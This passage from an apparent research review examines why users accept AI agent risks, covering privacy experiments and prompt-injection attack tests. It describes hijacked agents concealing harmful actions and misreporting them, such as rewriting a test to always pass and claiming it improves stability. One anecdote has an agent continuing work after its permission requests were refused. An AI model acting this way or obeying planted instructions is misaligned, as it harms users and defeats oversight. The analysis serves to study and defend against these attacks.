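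Twelve of the 16 participants were aware of the risk in general terms but had no concrete idea what a skill could do. Some thought a skill was a reusable set of instructions, while others suspected it might run code. Many first described the agent as an advanced chatbot, and some assumed it would stop and ask before each meaningful action. They could name one or two things the agent might access, such as their documents, but overlooked others. After the interviewer brought up browser passwords and system settings, one participant said, "I did not really know where the boundary was."

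Participants were no more confident about what happens after a task. They doubted they could tell which settings an agent had changed or what else it had downloaded, and some weren't sure uninstalling it would remove everything. One said, "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed." By their own account, they would probably miss an attack that quietly altered their computer.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps among 15 Chinese users of agents that operate websites and apps. All but one were men, and 11 had postgraduate degrees. They worried most about the screenshots that such agents take to see a page, because a screenshot captures whatever else is on the screen. Few knew where the images went, and some guessed, without evidence, that the company behind the agent used them for training. Others mistakenly believed that the agents could collect internal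 company files from a laptop. The documentation hadn't corrected any of this, and one participant said of it, "as a user, I'm never going to read it."

Several of these users took precautions anyway. They browsed in incognito mode, kept the agent on a separate computer or gave it made-up data. They wanted control over payments and screenshots but did not want to supervise every step.

Most of the participants' fears concerned the company behind the agent, which might collect too much data, reuse it or sell it. One participant imagined an attacker taking control of the browser and sending data out by email. An indirect prompt injection can have a similar result, but it starts with a planted instruction instead of a break-in. Neither interview study reports how many participants had heard of prompt injection, so it is unclear how common that knowledge is among users.

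To protect themselves, Zhang and colleagues' participants judged agents partly by the company's reputation, while those in the OpenClaw study looked for popular skills and polished tutorials, or trusted a technical friend to set up the agent. Choosing a reputable company is a sensible response to the fear that the company will misuse data. It protects users less against an attacker who plants instructions in an email, because an honest company's agent still reads that email.

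### How practitioners decide what to allow

Software developers have had more practice than most people at supervising agents, because coding agents regularly ask them for permission to run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

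Practitioners mostly rely on rules of thumb. Nearly all survey respondents (98%) were more willing to grant a request if it was read-only, and 81% were more willing if the access had clear limits. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). Most would never give an agent sensitive data (62%), or email or other personal information (59%).

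These practitioners know agents well, and a majority rule out the access that consumers give to Muse and Dots. The comparison makes them look somewhat more cautious than they are, because an agent that writes software seldom needs access to anyone's mailbox and they lose little by refusing it.

The rules of thumb work best when a request looks out of place, as when one interviewee's agent asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. An attack through email could instead lead the agent to ask to send an email during a task about email. That request would fit the task, and only the address or the attachment would reveal the attack. The preference for read-only access limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still pick up the attacker's instructions by reading. Salerno and colleagues don't mention prompt injection in their results. The interviewers may not have raised it, but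 practitioners would probably have mentioned it if they had it in mind when they made these decisions.

Among practitioners, 48% said they read agents' requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. Another interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

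Users face the same pressures when they check an agent's work afterwards. Among respondents, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, but 42% sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews with 17 other developers, who also described using spot checks and rough judgment instead of full review.

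People nevertheless ask for more information to read. Of the practitioners, 58% wanted lasting logs of what the agent had done, and participants in the OpenClaw study preferred a record afterwards to more warnings beforehand. Peng and Li may have encouraged this preference by showing participants mock-ups of such a record, which they were designing at the time. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study liked the idea of a notice after the task but admitted that they would probably skip it.

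Even practitioners who pay close attention sometimes can't tell what an agent has done. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging code. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Such overreach can happen without an attacker, and users may find it hard to distinguish from a hijacking.

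### Which explanation the answers fit

The answers partly fit the idea that users don't know what they are accepting. Participants in the OpenClaw study changed their view of the agent once they heard what it could access, much as that idea predicts. But uninformed users may accept the risk for other reasons. To show that ignorance *causes* them to accept it, researchers would have to inform some users and see whether they then gave their agents less access. The practitioners are evidence against a simple version of the idea, because they know a good deal about agents and a fifth of them still approve requests by default.

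Fourteen of Peng and Li's 16 participants gave urgency, pressure or the influence of others as reasons for approaching agents. One, who worried about being left behind, said, "I did not start from asking whether it was safe." These participants felt they had no choice but to keep up with the technology, even though using it was optional. This differs from the resignation that Draper and Turow described, because they hadn't given up on their privacy. The sample was small and young, and Peng and Li recruited partly through university mailing lists and online AI communities. Even in a random sample of 16, a finding shared by 12 people would be consistent with a true proportion anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

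Some people who feel overwhelmed by managing their privacy may even see an agent as the solution. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary agents that would manage their privacy for them. The three favorites all cleaned up data that people had already shared, with partial or full autonomy. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. The storyboards showed agents that worked, so participants may have responded more favorably than they would to a real product. Such an agent would also need access to much of the data its user was worried about.

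The practitioners' remarks about skipping requests fit two explanations equally well. Someone who says that constant clicking defeats the point of an agent may have weighed the effort against the risk correctly, as Herley would argue, or may have the bias toward the present that Acquisti modeled.

People's descriptions of their own habits may also be inaccurate. In the practitioner survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% of them said they read permission requests carefully. In the same survey, 73% believed they fully understood what agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. People who adopted an agent months ago may give reasons they didn't have at the time. Interviews can also change the beliefs they are meant to record, and Peng and Li's participants spent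 part of the conversation learning what an agent could access.

Surveys cannot count attacks that users never noticed. Suppose 1% of respondents say an attacker has hijacked their agent, and users notice 5% of compromises, as in the earlier example. If attackers hit each victim only once and everyone answered honestly, the true share of victims would be about 20%.

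## Experiments on how much people disclose and delegate

People may not know why they connected their mailbox to an agent, but experiments can test possible reasons without asking them. If two groups face the same risk and only one gets a small reward for accepting it, the difference in what they give away shows the effect of the reward. Most such experiments concern shops and websites. Three recent ones concern AI agents, and they differ considerably in how much participants had to lose.

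### Small rewards and small obstacles

In an early experiment that Cofone describes, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public. Most of the people who said they were worried therefore almost certainly also agreed to disclose their data, which is less clear from the agent polls.

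In 2014, MIT started a project to get its undergraduates to try Bitcoin, and researchers built a larger experiment into the rollout of digital wallets to thousands of students. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order in which the wallets appeared, and this affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally won't take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

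These students made real choices about real data, and the results fit Acquisti's model of a bias toward the present. Ignorance explains the results less well, because giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. The incentive result also shows that people may give up other people's privacy for a small reward, as they do when they connect a mailbox to an agent.

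Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data. Meta's statement about separate virtual machines could reassure Muse users in the same way, although these machines don't stop an agent from obeying instructions in an email.

*Designing Consent*, by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, randomized the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many of them to choose one that was easier to reach, and many dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default setting applied. These were also real decisions, but whether someone clicked "accept" evidently depended as much on the banner as on the person.

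### The starting point changes the price

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested whether people put a stable price on privacy. They offered people an untracked $10 gift card and a $12 card whose use would be tracked. According to NDTV's *Web Privacy and How Consumers Let Down Their Guard*, graduate students made the offers at a mall outside Pittsburgh. Some shoppers got one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two, but the untracked card was always worth $2 less.

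| How the shopper met the choice | Share who took or kept the untracked card |
|---|---|
| Already held the untracked card | About 50% |
| Free choice, untracked card listed first | 42% |
| Free choice, tracked card listed first | 27% |
| Already held the tracked card | About 10% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows suggests that about 40% of shoppers would have kept whichever card they held. If each shopper had a fixed price for being tracked, the shares would be roughly equal. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the difference was unusually large here. Cofone puts the ratio of the two amounts at 5.47 in this experiment, against a typical 2.92 for other goods.

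The table is also the best evidence against the claim that people don't care about privacy. From the bottom row alone, a researcher would conclude that nine in ten shoppers value their privacy at less than $2, but in the top row half the shoppers turned down cash to keep it. Acquisti and colleagues therefore dispute the common conclusion that consumers are indifferent, and argue that how much people seem to care depends on the context.

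When researchers made privacy information prominent, shoppers paid moderately more to buy from merchants that protected their data. When it wasn't prominent, they didn't, which is consistent with the behavior of the German shoppers who saved a euro on a DVD. People also distinguish between kinds of data. In an experiment that asked people to name a price for revealing their weight or age, they wanted more money if they thought the answer was unflattering.

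People may still be choosing badly. If changing the order of two gift cards can move 15% of shoppers from one to the other, their choices are a poor guide to what they would want after careful thought.

The shoppers made a real decision about their own purchases, though little was at stake. An agent's user may face both versions of the choice in turn. Before they connect a mailbox, their email is private and they can refuse to share it. A month later, disconnecting it would mean losing help they have come to rely on, which puts them closer to the bottom row. Acquisti and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give more of it away and then feel they have even less. This resembles resignation, but a person could reach it without ever deciding that protection was hopeless.

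### Feeling in control

Control meant to help people protect themselves can also make them careless. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) ran three online survey experiments with students at a North American university. They varied how much control the students had over whether their information would be published, but not how far others could see and use it.

People who felt more in control became more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when it could identify them. Carnegie Mellon University (2012) summarized the result by saying that users with more privacy controls shared more, and with larger and possibly riskier audiences. In the worst case, a protective feature leaves people worse off. For example, if a setting halves the chance that each item leaks, but people respond by sharing three times as many items, the expected number of leaks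 rises by half.

The students were disclosing information about themselves. The result favors the explanation that their judgment was biased, because a feeling about one part of the risk changed how they responded to all of it.

An agent can create this feeling by handing control back to the user at the right moment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, tested such an agent on 450 Americans. Each participant supplied six facts about their life, three harmless and three that they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for them in a text chat, either to hold a weekly work meeting or to plan a family trip. Software played the other two people.

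The researchers formed nine groups of 50 by varying which facts the agent could use and when it needed the participant's approval to send a message. The agent could use all six facts, only the harmless ones, or none. It needed approval for every message, for no messages, or only for those that a separate detector flagged as a possible leak. Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern on a seven-point scale. The ratings below are calculated from the published regression for a man of average age without a bachelor's degree.

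| What the agent could use | User approves every message | Agent hands back possible leaks | Agent sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts, secrets included | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Only the harmless facts | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Nothing about the user | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Among people whose agent knew their secrets, those who approved every message were about as concerned as those who could only watch. Having the agent hand possible leaks back to the user lowered concern by 0.8 points and raised trust by about half a point on a similar scale. Willingness to use the agent also rose, but that increase could be due to chance.

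Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to perceived control. People felt more in control when the agent consulted them occasionally than when it consulted them every time, although approving everything gives a user more actual control. The researchers suggest that constant approval is tiring. Fatigue is a doubtful explanation here because each participant's agent produced only five messages, though constant approval may become tiring over months of use.

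The researchers' main conclusion is that handing control back "flattens" the effect of giving an agent personal data. It does, but partly through an unwelcome increase in concern. The table shows that concern fell in the top row but rose by a full point in the bottom row, among people whose agent knew nothing about them. Perhaps using an agent that watches for leaks makes people think about the risk.

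For each of the 150 people in the top row, the agent put at least one of their secrets into its messages. Afterwards, 37% of them said the messages had contained nothing sensitive, although they had written down those secrets themselves only minutes before. Judging by the counts, 34 of 50 people noticed the leak when the agent handed possible leaks back to them, 31 of 50 when they approved every message, and 29 of 50 when they could only watch. The researchers read this as an improvement, but differences that small could easily be chance.

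Among those who noticed, 28 people removed at least one secret when the agent handed control back at possible leaks, and 30 did when they had to approve everything. Handing control back made people feel safer but did not clearly lead more of them to stop a leak. The test also favored the detector, because the researchers replaced 11 people for whom it had missed a leak and never given a correct warning.

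These participants used their real secrets, but nobody they knew could read the chat. The editing was the only behavior measured. Most of the outcomes are ratings, and willingness to use an agent is an intention.

The ratings partly support the idea of a bargain, since willingness correlated much more strongly with perceived usefulness than with perceived control or sensitivity. But people who found the agent useful also tended to be less concerned, as Slovic's work would predict, and one questionnaire can't show which feeling came first. Nor did access to the secrets lead more people to find the agent useful. Of the people whose agent could use them, 81% found it useful, compared with 89% when it knew only the harmless facts and 86% when it knew nothing. The 37% who overlooked a leak are better evidence that users don't know what they are accepting.

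### Missing a leak in an agent's draft

A year earlier, some of the same researchers looked more directly at whether people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 Americans one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or posting online as a therapist. Participants read invented notes and messages and wrote a reply. They then saw an agent's draft and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good.

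The researchers deliberately picked drafts that leaked private information. One revealed confidential work to the mother, and another revealed details of a patient's recovery to the public. Nobody mentioned privacy until the participants had chosen. The researchers then pointed out the leaked items and asked how harmful disclosing each one would be.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in their own replies, participants disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. In the replies they accepted, the figure rose to 55.0%. This counts "both look good" as acceptance, because an agent's draft normally goes out unless the user objects. The figure was 38.4% when counting only people who preferred the agent's draft.

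The true rise was probably smaller. The researchers sorted nearly all the participants into six groups, and the groups don't add up to 55%.

| Reply they accepted, and the main reason | Rated any leaked item as harmful afterwards? | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, because the agent revealed too much | Yes | 28.3% |
| Their own, often because it sounded like them | Yes | 12.7% |
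| Their own, often because it sounded like them | No | 7.3% |
| The agent's or both, because it was useful | Yes | 21.3% |
| The agent's or both, because it was useful | No | 19.3% |
| Mixed, but their own reply already leaked the same items | Yes | 9.7% |

By the study's definition, people who rated nothing as harmful can't have leaked anything harmful. The increase can therefore come only from the fourth group, whose disclosure rose from 9.6% to 100% when they accepted the agent's draft. This adds about 19 percentage points to the original 15.7% across all participants, for a total of about 35%, which is still more than double. The 55% seems to include the fifth group as well.

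Only the 28.3% in the first group rejected the draft because it leaked. Another 20% avoided the leak only because they wanted to sound like themselves, and they might have accepted a draft that imitated their style better. The last group, at 9.7%, comes closest to the traditional privacy paradox, because its members themselves wrote the things they later called harmful. It is less than half the size of the group that protected the information in their own writing but missed it in the agent's.

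Almost 64% of participants said they would rather check the agent's reply before it went out. In this test, participants did check the reply, with their own version beside it, and most still didn't object to the leak.

The notes were invented and nothing was sent to anyone, so participants risked nothing of their own, and their choice was a stated preference. They may have been less careful with a fictional company's plans than they would be with their own employer's. The harm ratings may also be too high, because the researchers had just presented the items as possible privacy violations. Writing a reply first probably made participants more attentive than a real agent's users would be. Every draft leaked information, so the experiment can't show how often agents leak information.

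The result mostly supports the idea that users don't know what they are accepting. The information was on the screen, but people needed someone to point it out. The share of participants who mentioned privacy worries rose from 15.3% before the task to 36.7% after it. But after learning about the leak, people in the fourth group trusted the agent somewhat less yet remained about as comfortable letting it do such tasks, which looks more like knowingly accepting the risk in exchange for the help.

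Participants also tended to rate disclosing other people's information as less harmful than disclosing their own. This is the same externality as in the mailbox example, and it means a user may protect their own secrets reasonably well but do a poor job of protecting their friends'.

### Permissions that last

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied standing permissions by asking 203 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For tasks such as booking travel, participants decided whether the assistant could share each piece of data always, this time only, not this time, or never. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

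On average, participants chose "always" for about a third of the data and "never" for about a tenth. They chose "always" much more often for entertainment tasks (56%) than for finance tasks (22%). They also often withheld obviously sensitive items, such as a child's name or passport details, and withheld a Social Security number 46% of the time when the task required it. This selectiveness suggests that they cared at least somewhat about privacy.

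Participants' stated worries predicted some of these choices. Those who named travel as an area of concern chose "always" for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% for all participants. For financial data, the figure was 22% both for those who named finance as a concern and for all participants, perhaps because even people who hadn't named it were cautious about money.

Participants were much worse at spotting unneeded data that looked harmless. Only 3% never overshared, and nobody made the appropriate choice for every item. When they believed an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, which supports the idea that users lack information. But when they correctly judged an item unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time, so a lack of information can't be the whole problem.

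Participants risked no real data and only said what they would do. Wu and colleagues asked about privacy at the start to make participants more careful. Real users get no such reminder but face real consequences, so they could be either less or more careful than the participants.

The researchers wanted to spare users these decisions, so they built a program that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It uses a language model for new kinds of data. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it answered only the cases it was confident about. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person, and rose by 10.8 percentage points with answers to one to four earlier requests.

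These results are less impressive when compared with those of a program that always says yes. If the published error rates refer to decisions to share, participants shared in about 70% of the test cases, so such a program would have been right about 70% of the time. The predictor clearly beats that only when it has information about the user. About 7% of the data it released would also be data that the user wanted to withhold. Releasing a song title by mistake would hardly matter, but releasing a single bank password would be enough to do harm.

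A more accurate program would still repeat people's mistakes, because it learns from what they choose. If users routinely share data that a task doesn't need, a program that predicts their choices perfectly will share it for them, and they will no longer see the request. Based on their work on leaking drafts, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents should instead follow the preferences people express once they understand what a disclosure would reveal. They concede that finding out these preferences takes effort from users, who got an agent to save effort.

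## Attack tests: how often a hijacked agent's reply shows nothing wrong

In the experiment on leaking drafts, most people let the private detail through even though it was on the screen. After an indirect prompt injection, the agent's reply may show no sign of the attack, and tests on agents can measure how often that happens.

An ordinary attack success rate counts only whether the attacker got what they wanted, not whether the agent's reply showed that something was wrong. Suppose two hijacked agents each email their user's bank statements to a stranger. One ends its summary of the inbox with "I also sent your statements to the accountant who asked for them", while the other gives only the summary. The first user can call the bank within minutes, but the second has no reason to. A standard test records one success in each case.

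Most evaluations check whether the agent carried out the planted instruction and whether its response was still useful, according to the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026). The agent in the mail example did both, and its user saw nothing wrong. *CodeIPI*, a test of coding agents from the British government's AI Security Institute, records how often an agent flagged the planted instruction, but only among attacks that the agent resisted. In August 2026, *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) proposed splitting the attack success rate into successes that the final reply hides and successes that it discloses.

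### A competition that required a clean reply

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. To succeed, attackers normally had to make an agent both do something harmful and give a final reply that hid the attack from the user. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

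The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, a user asks an agent to do an ordinary task, and the attacker controls part of one item that the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent mail, and the hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In another, the user asks for a five-star product review, and the agent posts a one-star review and reports that the five-star review is up. In a third, a coding agent rewrites a software test so that it always passes, then says the change improves stability.

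The researchers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the user's task, so the practitioners' habit of looking more closely at unexpected requests would not help much here.

To score an attack, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's last turn and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. One criterion was always about concealment, and some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done.

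### How often the reply passed

The published success rates count only attempts that passed every check, so they understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply passed in 23.7% of such cases. The table shows the same calculation for the four models for which Dziemian and colleagues report both rates in full. The counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

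| Model | Harmful actions per 1,000 attempts | Reply passed | Reply failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 160 | 85 | 75 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 13 | 18 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 24% |

Opus took about a third fewer harmful actions than Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, but its attack success rate was more than 60% lower. Most of that advantage came from its replies, which more often showed that something was wrong. An ordinary test stops at the action, so it would have shown only the smaller gap and missed the difference in replies, which matters most to a user whose agent has already taken a harmful action.

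Dziemian and colleagues conclude that obeying a planted instruction and hiding it are at least partly independent. Among the three Claude models, those that resisted attacks better also revealed successful attacks more often in their replies. Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern: Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but when it did take a harmful action, its reply showed nothing wrong more often (37.8% against 33.2%). Among the models that took harmful actions in only 1% to 3% of attempts, 24% to 46% of the replies after a harmful action showed nothing wrong, depending on the model.

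These shares set a rough limit on how many harmful actions a user could detect from replies. If 53% of harmful actions come with a clean reply, someone who reads every reply perfectly will catch at most 47% that way. If 24% do, the limit is 76%. Clean replies alone therefore don't make the earlier example of a user who notices only 5% of compromises realistic. If replies were the only evidence, that user would also have to miss about nine in ten of the signs that do appear. Experiments with users are needed to test whether real people are that inattentive.

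The ceiling is rough partly because a reply could pass the check and still mention what the agent had done. In one scenario, the agent ran a destructive command and, to pass, had to describe it as maintenance that the project recommended. A user who knew the project might object to that claim. An agent that ran the command and gave no explanation would have failed the check, even though its user would have had less information to help them notice the attack.

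Other features of the scoring probably push the shares up. Seven of the 41 scenarios had no check on the reply, so any harmful action there counted as a success. If a tenth of harmful actions came from those scenarios, measured shares of 24% and 53% would fall to about 16% and 48% in the scenarios where the judge read the reply. Participants also submitted only a quarter of their attempts for scoring. They saw the agent's reply before choosing which to submit, so they had little reason to submit an attempt that the reply revealed.

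The attackers were trying to hide their attacks because they couldn't win otherwise. The shares are therefore more relevant to someone who wants to keep reading a mailbox for months without being noticed than to a thief who needs ten minutes to use a stolen password and may not care what the agent tells its owner afterwards.

The judge may have erred in the opposite direction. It had the criteria and could see the agent's actions as well as its words, so it could fail a reply over a hint that a hurried user would miss. The researchers based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and didn't adjust it using this data. The results are good evidence that clean replies are common when a determined attacker succeeds, but they don't show how often to expect them in everyday use.

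The competition also left out the user's other chances to notice, such as an approval request or a later call about the missed contract deadline. The action would usually appear in the agent's log, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so they judged the reply instead.

### What the attackers knew

The competition gave attackers advantages they would rarely have outside it. They could read the conversation between the user and the agent before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked companies to turn off the filters that often screen a model's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

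A real attack may last more than one turn, so an attacker who can plant several messages could adapt them to what the agent does. The competition didn't allow this. It also didn't let users ask follow-up questions, so the results don't show whether a hijacked agent would keep up the deception if a suspicious user asked, "Did you do anything else?"

Ten of the 13 models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they didn't work through a problem in text before acting. Reasoning provided a modest benefit when the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese model: about 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, had reasoning on throughout.

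An average over attempts can also understate the danger of an attack that has already been shown to work. Most of the 272,000 attempts were part of a search for working attacks, and most failed. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that they had originally fooled, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in the rerun set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The 0.5% rate therefore applies to an attacker who is still searching, and the risk is closer to 50% for a user who encounters a working attack in the situation it was made for.

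The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results reflect what a small group of practiced attackers can do more than what a typical member of the public can.

### Success rates since the competition

The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the latest versions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both connected to a web browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's comparable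 Auto-review mode and 19.03% in its less restricted Full Access mode.

The automated check could add little protection for the Claude models in this test, because attacks on them succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time without it. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so the number of scenarios is a better measure of how much the test covered. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who worked on the current model might do better. A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger,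 whom Willison (2026) describes as one of the most credible researchers in the field, reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that, by his count, worked 80% of the time.

The comparison with OpenAI also calls for some caution, because Anthropic paid for a test of its own product against a rival's. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which made the comparison fairer. But the test left out the protections built into each company's browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

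Companies also report attack tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

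The same card shows how much these figures depend on the attacker. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The extra screening in the table checks whatever the agent reads for planted instructions.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' attacks, auto mode on | 0% | Not in the test |
| Fixed attacks from competitions, one attempt | 0.4% | 0.1% |
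| Fixed attacks from competitions, up to 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Trained attacker, extra screening on | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Trained attacker, extra screening off | 90.9% | 56.9% |

For one model, the attack success rate in 2026 ranged from 0% to 91%. Anthropic calls the trained attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have its advantages. That is reasonable, since few can practice on the exact situation they will face. But real attackers aren't limited to old attacks, so a well-resourced attacker's success rate probably falls between those of the fixed attacks and the trained attacker.

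Fable 5.1's figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards flag as possibly involving dangerous knowledge of hacking. All of the trained attacker's successes in the last row came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against misuse for hacking had therefore exposed users to hijacked agents, and Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact.

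A model's published attack success rate can also rise. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time. In the September card, the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison. Anthropic had also changed the safeguards it used during testing, so the added attacks may not explain the whole rise. Newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique from a Norwegian research institute, points out that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 for approved organizations, got worse at blocking these attacks, and that the card reported this quietly under a reassuring headline.

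The September figures are one version old, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Neither Trajectory Labs' results nor the rates in the September card separate successful attacks that the user could have seen in the reply from those that stayed hidden. The best large-scale figures on concealment are still the competition's 24% to 53%, but they come from models that most users no longer use. Newer models might disclose more of what they have done, or they might just write smoother summaries.

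### Why safer agents may hide just as much

A lower success rate is good for users, because fewer of them will have their statements stolen. It doesn't follow that those who do will be more likely to find out. The number of hidden compromises is a product of three things:

hidden compromises = attacks × success rate × share that stay hidden

The success rate here counts every attack that produces the harmful action, whether or not the agent discloses it in its reply. Lowering this rate reduces hidden and disclosed compromises by the same proportion, unless the share that stays hidden also changes. The figures below are invented and assume that agents read a million planted messages in each case.

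| | Success rate | Share hidden | Compromises | Hidden | Disclosed in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Agents resist far better | 0.1% | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Agents resist better, attackers hide better | 2.5% | 80% | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

In the second row, a user's risk is 50 times lower, but a successful attack still has a 40% chance of leaving no sign in the reply. This reduction also depends on the number of attacks staying the same. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and as Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card, an attacker can send the same one to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. Fifty times as many messages would bring the number of compromises back to 50,000.

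The third row is more troubling because just as many people lose data without any sign of it in the reply as at the start, even though the success rate has halved. Users see only a sixth as many hijackings as before, so anyone judging by experience would conclude that the problem was nearly over. Nothing in the competition shows that this is happening, but the Amazon models show that resistance to attacks and concealment of successful ones can rise together.

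To reduce the share of attacks that stay hidden, developers would have to change what the user sees after an attack. They could train agents to report every action the user didn't request, though a planted instruction might override that training too. They could also have the software around the model list any messages sent or payments made, since an attacker who controls only the model's words can't edit that list. The list would have to be much shorter than today's logs for anyone to read it, and the user would still have to recognize which entry didn't belong.

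## Laboratory research on watching for rare failures

Even a short list of an agent's actions helps only if the user can spot the entry that doesn't belong. Psychologists have tested people on tasks like this since the 1940s, usually with radar operators, pilots, baggage screeners or radiologists in mind. Little of this work involves AI agents, but it suggests that people who supervise them will miss a larger share of bad actions when those actions are rare, often for reasons that have little to do with laziness.

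### Watching a system that usually works

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study in which British military personnel watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they caught and the more slowly they responded. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all helped, as did amphetamines for a short while.

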